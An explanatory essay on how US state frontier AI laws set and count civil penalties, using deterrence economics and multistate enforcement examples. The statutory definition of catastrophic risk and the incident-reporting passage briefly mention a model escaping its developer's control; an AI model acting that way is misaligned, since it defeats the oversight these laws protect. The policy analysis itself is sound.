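# Setting penalties for frontier AI developers when other states may add their own

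## What the state laws punish, and how much they charge

Frontier AI laws are US state statutes that require developers of the most powerful AI models to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, follow what they have published, and report serious safety incidents. California enacted the first in September 2025, followed by New York in December 2025 and Illinois in July 2026. In each state, the attorney general can sue a developer that breaks the law and ask a court for a civil penalty, which the developer pays to the state separately from any compensation it may owe victims. The maximum penalty per violation is $1 million in California and $3 million in New York and Illinois. Only companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue can incur these penalties.

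One company's conduct can break the laws of several states at once, so a legislature that thinks its own penalty is too small might expect other states' penalties to make up the difference. Whether that is reasonable depends partly on what the laws punish and how they count violations.

### Who the laws cover

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose AI model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including those used for fine-tuning and other later training. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had over $500 million in revenue in the preceding calendar year. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act) and Illinois's SB 315 use the same two thresholds. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins' client alert *Illinois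 Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), a developer covered in California or New York will almost certainly be covered in Illinois too, provided it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model there.

Some duties bind every frontier developer, but only large ones face the civil penalties. Although a company with a frontier model and $400 million in revenue must report a serious incident to California, the state cannot fine it under SB 53 for failing to do so. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a staff analysis of the pending bill for a hearing on September 11, 2025, reprints a joint letter in which the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations objected to this distinction. The groups argued that small firms can also build risky models, and gave the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example.

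### What a developer must do

The duties concern "catastrophic risk", which all three laws define the same way. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

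A large frontier developer must write, publish and comply with a safety framework, a document that describes how the developer will assess and limit such risks. The framework must cover ten topics, including the capability thresholds at which a model counts as dangerous, the safeguards that apply beyond those thresholds, the security of unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and the risks of using a model inside the company. The developer must review the framework every year.

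Besides the framework, developers must publish a transparency report with each new frontier model, and large developers must include summaries of their risk assessments. Large developers must also send the state summaries of the risks from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control that causes death or injury, within 15 days in California and within 72 hours in New York and Illinois. All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours when an incident threatens imminent death or serious injury. The laws also prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith.

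Illinois also requires an annual audit by an independent third party, unlike the other two states. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version the state Senate passed, gives auditors access to unredacted documents and bars developers from tying an auditor's pay to the audit's result.

None of the laws sets a safety standard that a framework must meet. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026) describes California's law as trusting companies to design their own risk management and giving government bodies the means to check their claims. The duty most closely connected to safety is a duty to keep commitments that the developer wrote itself. The developer may rewrite them, so long as it publishes any material change and a justification within 30 days. A company that finds a commitment too costly can therefore weaken it instead of breaking it, and a higher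 penalty would make weakening it more attractive.

### Which failures carry a penalty

In California a large frontier developer becomes liable for a civil penalty if it does any of the following:

- fails to publish or transmit a compliant document that the law requires
- makes a prohibited false or misleading statement
- fails to report a critical safety incident
- fails to comply with its own safety framework

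The amended RAISE Act, in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, punishes the same violations. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 0538*, the enacted form of SB 315, also punishes failure to obtain the yearly audit.

None of the three lists includes harm. If a developer's model contributed to a disaster, but the developer had followed its framework, told the truth and reported on time, these laws would impose no civil penalty. Harm could still affect the penalty for a violation, since courts set the amount by the violation's "severity", but no statute specifies how to measure severity or sets a minimum penalty.

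| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governor signed | September 29, 2025 | December 19, 2025; since amended | July 6, 2026 |
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audit duties from January 1, 2028 |
| Maximum for a first violation | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Maximum for each later violation | $1 million | $3 million | $3 million |
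| Who can seek the penalty | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |

As of early December 2026, only California can impose penalties under these laws. New York and Illinois can do so from January 1, 2027, but Illinois will not require a safety framework until a year later. Until then, Illinois probably cannot penalize a developer for breaking its own framework, so only California and New York are likely to have a usable penalty for that violation in 2027.

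A comparison by the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) still lists New York's maximum penalties as $10 million and $30 million, which were correct for an earlier text. Some secondary pages list California's maximum for repeat violations as $10 million, but the enacted California section has no separate tier for repeat violations and no figure above $1 million.

Private citizens cannot collect these penalties. New York and Illinois state expressly that their laws create no private right of action, so an injured person cannot sue under them. California's law has no such provision, but only the attorney general can seek its civil penalty. The California law does let employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents sue if a developer retaliates against them for reporting dangers or violations. All three laws preserve existing remedies, so a victim could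 still bring any claim that ordinary tort law allows.

### What counts as one violation

Each maximum applies "per violation", and no statute defines the term, so the total penalty can depend more on how a court counts violations than on the figure in the statute. Suppose a developer's framework promises a weapons-risk test of every deployed model each quarter, and the developer skips the test for two models throughout a year, missing eight tests in all. A court might find one violation (the developer did not comply with its framework), two (one for each model) or eight (one for each test). California's maximum would then be $1 million, $2 million or $8 million. In New York or Illinois, it would be $1 million, $4 million or $22 million if every violation after the first counts as a later one.

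If each day of non-compliance counted as a separate violation, a year would carry a maximum penalty of $365 million in California and over $1 billion in New York. The texts give little support for counting this way. New York and Illinois each have a separate penalty of $1,000 for every day that a large developer fails to file a required disclosure statement with the state. Because their legislatures wrote a daily count there and left it out of the main penalty section, a court could reasonably infer that they did not intend one in the main section. California has no daily penalty, so a court could not draw the same inference about SB 53.

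The case for counting violations by duty is stronger. A developer that skips a promised test, publishes a report saying the test took place, and then fails to report a resulting incident has committed three separate violations listed in the statute. The maximum penalty would then be $3 million in California and $7 million in New York or Illinois.

The New York and Illinois laws also don't specify whether a "subsequent" violation must come after a court has found an earlier one, or whether a second count in the same lawsuit is enough. If an earlier finding is necessary, the $3 million tier will not apply the first time a state sues a developer, however many violations the attorney general proves. A violation in one state also may not raise the penalty in another. Both penalty sections refer to duties under the state's own law, so on the natural reading a developer that has already paid a penalty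 in California would still be a first offender in New York.

### How the maxima fell

SB 1047, which California's legislature passed in 2024, would have set much higher penalties. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, it would have penalized developers whose models caused death, injury or property damage, or posed an imminent risk to public safety. The maximum penalty was 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, rising to 30% for repeat offenses. Since the bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, the maximums would have started at roughly $10 million and $30 million and risen with the training cost. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, objecting to which models it covered and the lack of evidence behind it, but he still called for "severe consequences for bad actors" in his veto message. The state bills of 2025 moved away from SB 1047's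 liability for developers and toward transparency, as Carnegie Endowment (2025) observed that July.

SB 53 originally set a maximum penalty of $10 million, with tiers that rose with the severity of the violation. After the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection passed the bill by 10 votes to 0, amendments replaced the tiers with a single maximum of $1 million. The committee listed the cut among changes made "to address opposition concerns". The same amendments removed the requirement for independent audits, which would have begun in 2030, and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. The committee's analysis called the new penalty "much more lenient" than SB 1047's.

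The Chamber of Commerce and its co-signers still objected. They called $1 million "excessive" for what might be a paperwork error, and asked for at least 60 days for companies to correct a violation before facing a penalty. The enacted law has no such period. Anthropic, one of the developers the law would bind, supported the bill, arguing in its letter that without common rules, competition could push companies to cut back their safety and disclosure programs.

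New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with maximum penalties of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul would sign it only if it was amended, according to *The new frontier*, an article from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The amendment cut the maximums to $1 million and $3 million. *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, an alert from another law firm, Morrison Foerster, presents the cut as part of a broader alignment with California's law, which might make it easier for developers to comply in both states. The alert quotes no lawmaker on the reason for the cut, so it doesn't establish that alignment was the motive.

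When the Illinois bill left the Senate, it already set the same maximum penalties as New York's amended law, and the final act kept them. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill, the Daily Herald reported, and only five senators and no House members voted against it.

### Did anyone count on the other states?

No lawmaker in these documents argued that a low penalty was acceptable because other states would add their own. The recorded reason for California's penalty is opposition to the bill, and the explanation offered for New York's is consistency with California. Someone may have made the argument in a floor debate or private negotiation that these documents don't cover.

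The legislatures knew about one another's work. Dunne (2026), in *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, says the three laws look like an "intentionally coordinated set". Capitol News Illinois reported that Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 as part of a push for states to build a national framework in place of federal rules. But this coordination concerns which duties exist, and states can copy one another's duties without considering what their fines add up to.

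California's committee came closest to addressing the question. Its analysis compared the new $1 million maximum with New York's pending penalties of $10 million and $30 million but drew no conclusion from the difference. Within about three months, New York cut its penalties while bringing its law closer to California's. If California's legislators had relied on New York to supply the missing deterrence, they would have been wrong. This is only one episode, but it shows that such reliance can fail because the state with the higher penalty may lower it in response to the other state's law.

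### The choice facing a legislature

A statute's maximum penalty is more than a company can expect to pay for a violation, because some violations go undetected, and an attorney general may decline to sue over others or may lose in court. The probability of punishment is the chance that a violation is detected, pursued and penalized. The expected penalty is each state's penalty multiplied by the probability of punishment there, added up across every state that can impose one.

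Suppose a developer would save $2 million by skipping a set of tests, and the probability of punishment in each state is one half. A single state would have to charge $4 million to cancel the saving, because half of $4 million is $2 million. A penalty like this, large enough to deter even if no other state sets one, is a stand-alone penalty. If three states all set penalties, each can charge about $1.33 million and the expected total is still $2 million. Each of these is a shared penalty, which deters only in combination with the penalties of other states.

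Both choices can go wrong. If a state charges $1.33 million and the other two never sue, the expected penalty is about $670,000, less than the developer saves by skipping the tests. This is under-deterrence, an expected penalty too small to stop harmful conduct. If all three states enforce and charge $4 million each, the expected penalty is $6 million, three times the saving. A penalty that large can lead to over-deterrence, in which a company also gives up worthwhile conduct, for instance by delaying a useful and reasonably safe model for fear of a technical breach. Under today's maximum penalties for a first violation, the expected penalty in this example would be $1.5 million even if all three states enforced, which is still less than the developer saves.

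The number of states with penalties could also change. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts, while the federal government has opposed state regulation of frontier AI. A legislature therefore has to decide whether to set its penalty on the assumption that other states will add theirs, before it knows which other penalties will exist or whether anyone will enforce them.

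## How large a penalty must be when one state acts alone

A stand-alone penalty has to deter violations without help from other states. Economists calculate it from either what a company gains by breaking the law or the harm it risks causing. The gain is usually easier to estimate for AI safety violations, but penalties based on harm have advantages when a state can measure the harm.

### The basic rule

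Suppose a company gains G by breaking a law and then pays a penalty f with probability p. On average, breaking the law leaves it better off by G − pf. A company that cares only about its average profit will comply when pf is at least G, so the penalty must be at least G/p.

Jeremy Bentham reasoned along these lines in 1789, and Becker (1974) formalized the idea as an economic theory in *Crime and Punishment*, first published in 1968. A state may also want the company to bear the harm it causes, H. Polinsky and Shavell (2005) show in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* that the penalty should then be H/p. This makes the expected penalty equal to the harm, so the company breaks the law only if it gains more than others lose. In their model this is the best outcome, because they count the company's gain as a benefit to society. Some writers would not count gains from harmful acts, and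 on that view the state should deter more of them, perhaps all.

### A worked example

Suppose a state requires a safety test, a developer would save $10 million by skipping it, and the probability of punishment is 0.5. The gain-based penalty is $10 million divided by 0.5, or $20 million.

Now suppose that skipping the test adds 0.4 percentage points to the chance of an accident that causes $5 billion in losses. The expected harm is 0.004 times $5 billion, or $20 million, and the harm-based penalty is $40 million. These numbers are invented, but they show how quickly the penalty grows as punishment becomes less likely:

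| Probability of punishment | Gain-based penalty | Harm-based penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10 million | $20 million |
| 0.5 | $20 million | $40 million |
| 0.25 | $40 million | $80 million |
| 0.1 | $100 million | $200 million |

Even if punishment were certain, the three states' $1 million maximum for a first violation could not deter a developer that saves more than that by breaking the law. A California court would have to find 20 violations to reach $20 million. A New York or Illinois court would have to find eight, if the higher maximum for later violations applies to every violation after the first.

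The $20 million figure also assumes that a developer that runs the test is never penalized. If a compliant developer would wrongly be penalized one time in ten, skipping the test raises its chance of a penalty by only 0.4, from 0.1 to 0.5, and the gain-based penalty rises to $25 million. A developer also acts on the probability it perceives, so if it thinks the chance of a penalty is 0.25 when it's really 0.5, a $20 million penalty won't deter it.

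A state could instead raise the probability of punishment by hiring investigators or requiring audits. Economists since Becker have pointed out that raising the penalty is usually cheaper, because a larger fine costs little more to collect. By the same reasoning, a state shouldn't try to stop every harmful violation, since at some point catching more violators costs more than the harm it prevents. But a very large penalty with a very small chance of punishment deters a company only if the company can pay the penalty and takes the small chance seriously.

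### Gain or harm?

Berkeley law professor Robert Cooter's 1984 distinction between sanctions and prices helps with this choice. According to a summary in the American Enterprise Institute's journal *Regulation* (1985), a sanction is a penalty for doing what the law forbids, while a price is a charge for doing what the law permits. Lawmakers should use sanctions when they know how people ought to behave but can't measure the harm in each case, and prices when they can measure the harm but don't know how much of the activity is desirable. *Property Rules and Liability Rules, Once Again* (Hylton 2006) describes the same choice as one between prohibiting conduct and making people pay for the injuries it causes.

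Cooter (1999) argues in *Punitive Damages, Social Norms, and Economic Analysis* that damages for forbidden acts should start from the injurer's gain. The damages have to take away slightly more than that gain, so that the injurer ends up worse off than if it had obeyed.

The choice matters most when compliance costs more than the expected harm. Suppose the test in the example cost $30 million instead of $10 million. With the harm-based penalty of $40 million, the developer would expect to pay $20 million, so it would skip the test. If the penalty is meant as a price, this is the right result, because the test costs more than the harm it prevents. If the legislature meant to forbid skipping the test, the penalty should have been at least $60 million.

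The state AI laws look more like sanctions than prices. They attach penalties to listed failures and don't let developers ignore their safety frameworks for a fee. So the natural minimum is a penalty based on the developer's gain from the violation. If the maximum penalty is far below that gain, it works as a low price for breaking the law, whatever the legislature intended.

Polinsky and Shavell (1993), in *Should Liability Be Based on the Harm to the Victim*, make a serious argument against gain-based penalties, which fail to deter if the state underestimates the gain even slightly. If the state thought the test cost $9.5 million and set the penalty at $19 million, the developer would expect to come out $500,000 ahead by skipping it, despite the $20 million in expected harm. With a harm-based penalty, the state in this example could underestimate the harm by almost half and still deter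 the developer.

Their paper illustrates the difference with a million hypothetical people, each able to commit an act whose gain and harm both range from $1 to $100. When courts misjudge gain and harm by up to $1, basing liability on gain lowers social welfare by 32% from the best possible outcome, while basing it on harm lowers it by less than 1%. Even when courts misjudge harm by up to $25, basing liability on harm lowers welfare by only 4%.

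Most of that disadvantage comes from setting liability exactly equal to the estimated gain, and a legislature can avoid this by adding a margin. As the paper notes, the federal racketeering law allows fines of up to twice an offender's gross profits. Doubling the gain-based penalty in the example to $40 million would still deter the developer if the state had underestimated the developer's savings by almost half. When the rule is vague or courts make mistakes, a margin may lead developers to take excessive precautions to avoid a wrongful penalty. This is much less of a problem when the duty is clear, such as running a named test before release.

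### Why safety failures strain the rule

The 0.4 percentage points is the least reliable number in the example, because there is no long record of AI catastrophes from which to estimate how much one skipped test adds to the risk. The harm-based penalty would be $4 million if the true figure were 0.04 points and $400 million if it were 4 points. The 1993 simulation doesn't cover errors of this size, so its case for harm-based penalties is weaker here.

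A developer's gain from skipping a test is easier to investigate, because its records should show what the test would have cost in staff and computing time. The value of releasing a model sooner is harder to estimate and could be much larger. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) models a race to build artificial general intelligence in which the winner takes nearly everything. A catastrophe hurts every competitor equally, whoever causes it, so its size doesn't affect when they choose to deploy. If that is even partly right, a state can't rely on developers' fear of disaster to make up for a low penalty. But the assumption that second place is worth almost nothing is extreme, and a few weeks' lead would be worth less in an ordinary commercial race.

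Many violations of the state laws are also failures to publish, file or report something. It's hard to say how much harm a missing risk summary causes. Its main effect may be to hide other violations, making them less likely to be punished. The probability of punishment also differs greatly between duties. Anyone can see that a company hasn't published a safety framework, but outsiders may never learn that a published risk assessment is false. A legislature that sets the same maximum penalty for both will probably deter companies from failing to publish a framework much better than it deters them from publishing a false assessment.

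A catastrophe can also cost more than the company owns. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, calls an injurer "judgment proof" if it can't fully pay for the harm for which it is liable. Someone with $30,000 in assets will treat a $100,000 liability like a $30,000 one. Shavell's corporate example is an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses. The utility weighs the plant's benefits against a possible loss of only $100 million, so it may build a plant that isn't worth the risk and then spend too little on safety.

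In Shavell's model, a company spends x on care, which lowers the probability of an accident, q(x). The best level of care for society minimizes x + q(x)L, where L is the loss from an accident. If the company must pay for any accident it causes but its assets, y, are less than L, it minimizes x + q(x)y instead and takes too little care. If y is small enough, it takes none.

The problem is less severe under a negligence rule, where a company that takes proper care owes nothing. Avoiding liability altogether is worth more to the company than making an accident slightly less likely, so it will take proper care even when its assets are somewhat smaller than the possible loss. Under the state AI laws, too, a developer that meets all its duties owes no penalty.

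Whether frontier developers are judgment-proof depends on the company and the disaster. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) considers this question for about $20 billion in damages, all or most of which insurers could feasibly cover. The largest technology companies could pay far more than a developer just above the $500 million revenue threshold. Such a developer might be unable to pay for even the $5 billion loss in the example. No company could pay for a catastrophe that killed a large part of the population.

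Compulsory insurance is one possible remedy. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) concludes that it tends to improve safety when insurers can observe how careful a company is, but weakens the incentive to be careful when they can't. An insurer could more easily check whether a developer ran a test than whether the developer ran it well.

### Penalizing the risk before the harm

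A state can avoid much of the judgment-proof problem by penalizing the dangerous act instead of waiting for an accident. Polinsky and Shavell's 2005 chapter gives the example of a company that stores chemicals in a substandard tank. The tank has a 10% chance of rupturing and causing $10 million in harm. If the state always catches the company, it can charge $10 million after a rupture or $1 million for using the tank, and both penalties deter equally well. But a company with $2 million in assets can pay only the smaller one.

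The difference is much larger in the AI example because the accident is much less likely. If the state could penalize the developer only after an accident, skipping the test would raise the chance of a penalty by 0.2 percentage points (0.4 points times the 0.5 probability of punishment). The gain-based penalty would have to be $5 billion and the harm-based penalty $10 billion. A developer with $3 billion in assets could lose no more than that, so its expected penalty would be only $6 million. Skipping the test saves it $10 million, so it would skip the test however large the penalty was. A $20 million penalty for skipping the test would deter the same developer, which could afford to pay it.

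This comparison slightly favors penalties imposed before an accident, when the probability of punishment is probably lower. A disaster prompts an investigation, but a skipped test that hurts nobody may never be discovered. Even if the probability were only 0.01, though, the gain-based penalty for skipping the test would be $1 billion, still well below $5 billion.

The state AI laws already penalize conduct rather than harm, which is a sound design, but the penalty amounts are a weakness. Under this design, a developer that follows its framework pays nothing for the risk that remains, so the penalty gives it no reason to train fewer dangerous models. Penalties for conduct also cover only the conduct that the rules describe. Polinsky and Shavell give the example of a factory whose pollution depends on both having a scrubber and cleaning it. If inspectors can verify only that the scrubber exists,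 the factory has too little reason to clean it. Similarly, a developer could run every test it promised but do each one poorly.

### What punitive damages could add

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, proposes another way to make companies pay for catastrophic risks. Weil claims that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes too large for compensation to be feasible. Ordinary damages can't deter these because nobody could collect the money. Weil would have courts add punitive damages in smaller cases, where an AI system has caused harm that its developer can pay for and the same conduct risked a catastrophe.

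Suppose that skipping the test also adds 4 percentage points to the chance of a smaller accident that causes $50 million in harm, and that nobody could collect damages for the $5 billion accident. The expected harm from the large accident is still $20 million. If victims of the small accident always win their lawsuits, courts would have to add $500 million in punitive damages ($20 million divided by 0.04) to the $50 million in compensation to make the developer bear the expected harm from the large one.

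The proposal extends the harm-based formula to losses that no court could make a company pay for. In a talk, Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026), Weil combined the proposal with strict liability, under which victims need not prove negligence, and with insurance requirements that increase with a model's dangerous capabilities.

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) objects that such an award would be unprecedented and might violate the Due Process Clause of the US Constitution. Courts might also struggle to identify which small harms accompany uninsurable risks, and developers would receive only a noisy signal about what to fix. The paper instead recommends a government insurance program that charges developers according to their risk.

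The objection about noise seems strong when juries would have to estimate the chance of a disaster that never happened. It applies less to a civil penalty for breaking a specific commitment, because the developer knows in advance what will trigger the penalty. A legislature could use Weil's reasoning without punitive damages by including losses too large for any company to pay in its estimate of the harm from a violation. It would still have to guess the probability of those losses.

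Weil also concedes that, under the proposal, companies might work to eliminate the small accidents that lead to lawsuits without doing much about the catastrophic risk. Society would then face much the same danger without the warnings those accidents provide. Weil would therefore allow punitive damages only to the extent that the most cost-effective precautions against the small harm would also reduce the uninsurable risk. This limit helps if courts can tell which precautions do both.

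### Making worse violations cost more

A penalty large enough to stop one violation can still fail to stop a worse one. Suppose a developer has promised to run three tests that cost $10 million each, and a court treats any failure to follow the framework as one violation with a $20 million penalty. If the developer skips all three tests and has a 50% chance of being penalized, it saves $30 million and expects to pay $10 million. Once it has skipped one test, the penalty gives it no reason to run the other two.

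Economists use the term marginal deterrence for the incentive to commit a lesser violation instead of a worse one. It requires expected penalties to rise with the seriousness of the violation. In the example, a $20 million penalty for each test would restore the incentive.

The current laws leave courts little room to scale penalties with severity, since each state sets the same maximum for a late document and an abandoned safeguard. A court can reserve the full $1 million for the worst cases, but it must then impose smaller penalties for everything else, and even $1 million is too little to deter a violation that saves a developer a large sum. The severity tiers that California dropped from SB 53 would have given courts more room. But under any rising scale, keeping a gap between the penalties for small and large violations can mean setting the lower ones too low to deter.

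### Will heavy penalties discourage reporting?

State officials depend on developers for much of what they know about AI incidents. If a report would lead to a large penalty, a developer may decide not to report, or not to look for problems at all. The legal scholar Jennifer Arlen, whose work Polinsky and Shavell cite, found that companies may avoid monitoring their employees if discovering and reporting a violation would make the company liable.

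Because the state AI laws don't penalize harm itself, the danger arises only when a report would reveal a violation, such as a broken commitment or a false statement.

In California, a developer that reports an incident and so reveals a skipped test faces a maximum penalty of $1 million for one violation. If it stays silent and the state finds out, the maximum is $2 million, because the missing report is a second violation. Assuming courts impose the maximum, staying silent carries a lower expected penalty whenever the chance of discovery is below one half. In New York and Illinois, the missing report could add $3 million as a later violation, for a total of $4 million, so staying silent carries a lower expected penalty only when that chance is below one quarter.

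So a heavier penalty discourages reporting if it applies to violations that a company reports, but encourages reporting if it applies only to violations that the company hides. Polinsky and Shavell show that a state can encourage reporting with almost no loss of deterrence if it charges companies that report slightly less than the expected penalty for staying silent. In the $10 million example, the state could charge $22 million for a hidden violation and $10.5 million for a reported one. A developer that stayed silent would pay $11 million on average, so it would report, and it would still lose $500,000 by skipping the test.

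This is harder to apply when a company can avoid learning about its own violations. Suppose a developer can lower its probability of punishment from 0.5 to 0.2 by not checking its own compliance. Its expected penalty falls to $4.4 million, and skipping the test is profitable again. To restore deterrence, the state would have to raise the penalty for unreported violations to about $55 million while leaving the penalty for reported ones at $10.5 million. A developer that searched honestly but missed a violation could then face the $55 million penalty too, which would be unfair and might deter useful work.

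A state can reduce the need for such a large gap by making violations harder to hide. California protects certain employees who report dangers, and Illinois will require independent audits from 2028. A state could also set a separate penalty for failing to monitor, so that a developer gains nothing by choosing not to look. None of the three laws provides a lower penalty for violations that a developer reports itself. Because the laws set no minimum penalty, an attorney general could still offer a lower one, but a developer deciding whether to report would have more reason to trust a published discount than to count on leniency.

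## What changes when several states can punish the same conduct

When several states can penalize a violation, and state i imposes a penalty fᵢ with probability pᵢ, a developer complies if the sum of pᵢ × fᵢ is at least its gain from the violation, G. With n identical states the sum is npf, so each state has to charge only G/(np), one nth of the G/p that a single state would have to charge alone.

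In the running example, the developer saves $10 million and each state has a 0.5 probability of punishing it. One state alone would need a $20 million penalty to deter the developer, while ten states can deter it with penalties of $2 million each.

| States that enforce | Penalty in each | Expected penalty | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $2 million | $10 million | Just complies |
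| 3 | $2 million | $3 million | Violates |
| 10 | $20 million | $100 million | Complies, with $90 million to spare |
| 3 | $1 million | $1.5 million | Violates |
| 20 | $1 million | $10 million | Just complies |

If each state fined a developer $1 million, the current maximum for a first violation, twenty states would have to enforce their laws before skipping the test stopped saving the developer money, and three states have passed such laws.

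The developer pays the full sum only if every state collects its entire penalty. If a state gives credit for what it has paid elsewhere, the developer pays less.

### More enforcers, but the same evidence

Having more states also makes it more likely that at least one acts. If each of n states acts independently with probability p, the probability that at least one acts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is 0.5, this is 0.75 for two states and over 0.99 for ten.

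Engineers install backup systems for the same reason. *Redundant Public-Private Enforcement*, by the Cornell law professor Clopton, draws on engineering and public administration to defend overlapping enforcement. The defense requires that the enforcers be diverse, just as a backup pump does little good if it runs on the same power supply as the main one.

State attorneys general may all learn about a skipped test from the same whistleblower, news story or published report. If none of these appeared, every state would miss the violation. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the evidence comes out, and each state then has a five-in-six chance of acting on it. Each state still has a 50% chance of punishing the violation, but the chance that at least one does can't exceed 60%, however many states there are.

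| Number of states | Chance that at least one acts, if independent | Chance with shared evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 75% | 58% |
| 3 | 88% | 60% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 60% |

Attorneys general also follow one another. Dishman's *Enforcement Piggybacking and Multistate Actions* describes how they can join a case that others have begun, as public and private enforcers routinely do. This may raise the probability of punishment in each state, since joining a case is easier than building one, but it also makes the states' decisions even less independent.

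Shared evidence doesn't change the expected penalty if each state's own probability stays at 0.5. Ten states charging $2 million each still produce an expected total of $10 million. The spread does change, because the developer now has a 40% chance of paying nothing and a 60% chance of paying about $17 million. A company that cares only about its average profit, and can afford the larger sum, will treat the two cases alike.

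The difference matters much more if the developer pays only once, however many states sue. The expected value of a single $20 million payment would be nearly $20 million with ten independent states, but only $12 million with ten states that depend on the same evidence.

### Why the average number of states is a poor guide

A legislature might estimate how many other states will enforce their penalties and set its own accordingly. Suppose that eighteen other states each have an even chance of enforcing a $2 million penalty. On average nine will, so a nineteenth state that adds its own $2 million can expect a total penalty of $20 million.

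Even if that estimate is right, the plan fails whenever eight or fewer of the others enforce, which happens 41% of the time. The times when twelve enforce don't make up for this, because a developer that already runs the test can't be deterred any further.

The state can protect itself by charging more than its share. How much this helps depends on whether the other states decide separately or together. In the last column below, either all eighteen other states enforce or none do, with even odds.

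| The state's own penalty | Chance of deterrence if the others decide separately | Chance if they all move together |
|---|---|---|
| $2 million | 59% | 50% |
| $4 million | 76% | 50% |
| $6 million | 88% | 50% |
| $8 million | 95% | 50% |
| $20 million | 100% | 100% |

An $8 million penalty gives almost as much protection as a $20 million one if the other states decide separately. But if they act together, a penalty helps only if it is at least as large as the state would need if no other state imposed one.

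Real states fall somewhere between these cases, but there is some reason to doubt that they decide separately. The frontier AI laws borrow heavily from one another, and New York lowered its maximum penalties while aligning its law with California's. In environmental law, Konisky and Woods's *The Environmental Race to the Bottom, Revisited* examined 35 years of state enforcement of federal surface mining and air pollution rules. It found that, as a race to the bottom predicts, lax enforcement elsewhere lowers a state's own enforcement more than strict enforcement elsewhere raises it. A state that sets a low penalty because it counts on its neighbors' penalties may therefore lead them to lower those penalties.

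Only a handful of companies train frontier models, and they may face similar costs for the same test, so a shortfall in the expected penalty could leave most of them undeterred at once. The problem would be milder if developers' gains were spread evenly between zero and $20 million. Every extra dollar of expected penalty would then deter a few more violations, and planning on the average would work well.

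### Weighing the two mistakes

A legislature can't be sure of avoiding both under-deterrence and over-deterrence, but it can compare the harm each would do. In a simple case, nine other states have enacted $2 million penalties, and either all of them enforce or none do.

| The state's own penalty | Expected total if the other nine enforce | Expected total if none of them does |
|---|---|---|
| $2 million | $10 million, enough to deter | $1 million, too little |
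| $20 million | $19 million, more than enough | $10 million, enough to deter |

Let q be the probability that the other nine enforce, and let O be the cost of over-deterrence in millions of dollars. In the example from the previous section, skipping the test causes $20 million in expected harm and saves the developer $10 million, so society loses $10 million if the developer isn't deterred. The expected cost is (1 − q) × $10 million for the low penalty and q × $O million for the high, stand-alone penalty. The state should choose the stand-alone penalty when q is less than 10/(10 + O).

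If over-deterrence would cost $2 million, the state should rely on the others only if it is more than 83% sure they will enforce. If it would cost $10 million, the cutoff is 50%, and at $40 million it falls to 20%.

A lot depends on O, which could be close to zero. When a duty is clear and courts punish only real violations, a developer can avoid even a $100 million expected penalty by running the test. But wrongful penalties add up across states. If ten states each charged $20 million and each wrongly penalized compliant developers one time in ten, a developer that did everything right would still expect to pay $20 million. The payments only move money from the developer to the states. Society loses whatever useful work the developer gives up to avoid them, such as releasing a model that would have been reasonably safe.

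One state is responsible for only a small part of that burden. By raising its own penalty from $2 million to $20 million, it adds $1.8 million to what a compliant developer expects to pay. But nine other legislatures may reason the same way. The stand-alone penalty can be the right choice for each state separately and still produce more total punishment than the ten would have chosen together.

### Why a state may leave the work to others

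In the examples so far, the states have wanted to prevent all of the harm. But a real legislature answers to its own residents, and most of the people an AI catastrophe would hurt live elsewhere.

Suppose a state's residents would bear a tenth of the $20 million in expected harm. If the state counts only their $2 million share, it will set a fine of $4 million ($2 million divided by 0.5). By itself, that fine adds only $2 million to the developer's expected penalty, so the developer skips the test.

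When states count only the harm to their own residents, their penalties can still add up to the right total, as long as every affected state takes part. If ten states each bear a tenth of the harm and each charges $4 million, the expected total is $20 million, which equals the full harm.

That condition doesn't hold today. California, New York and Illinois have roughly 22% of the US population. If the harm were spread evenly over the country, and each of the three charged for its own residents' share, the expected penalty would be about $4.4 million. The developer would still gain by skipping the test. No state would count harm to people outside the United States.

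Air pollution creates the same mismatch. *Downwind and Out*, a study of where companies put power plants, found that at least half of the emissions from coal plants leave the state within 12 hours. A cyberattack carried out by an AI model could spread its damage even more widely, and there would be nothing like a prevailing wind to help predict which states are most at risk.

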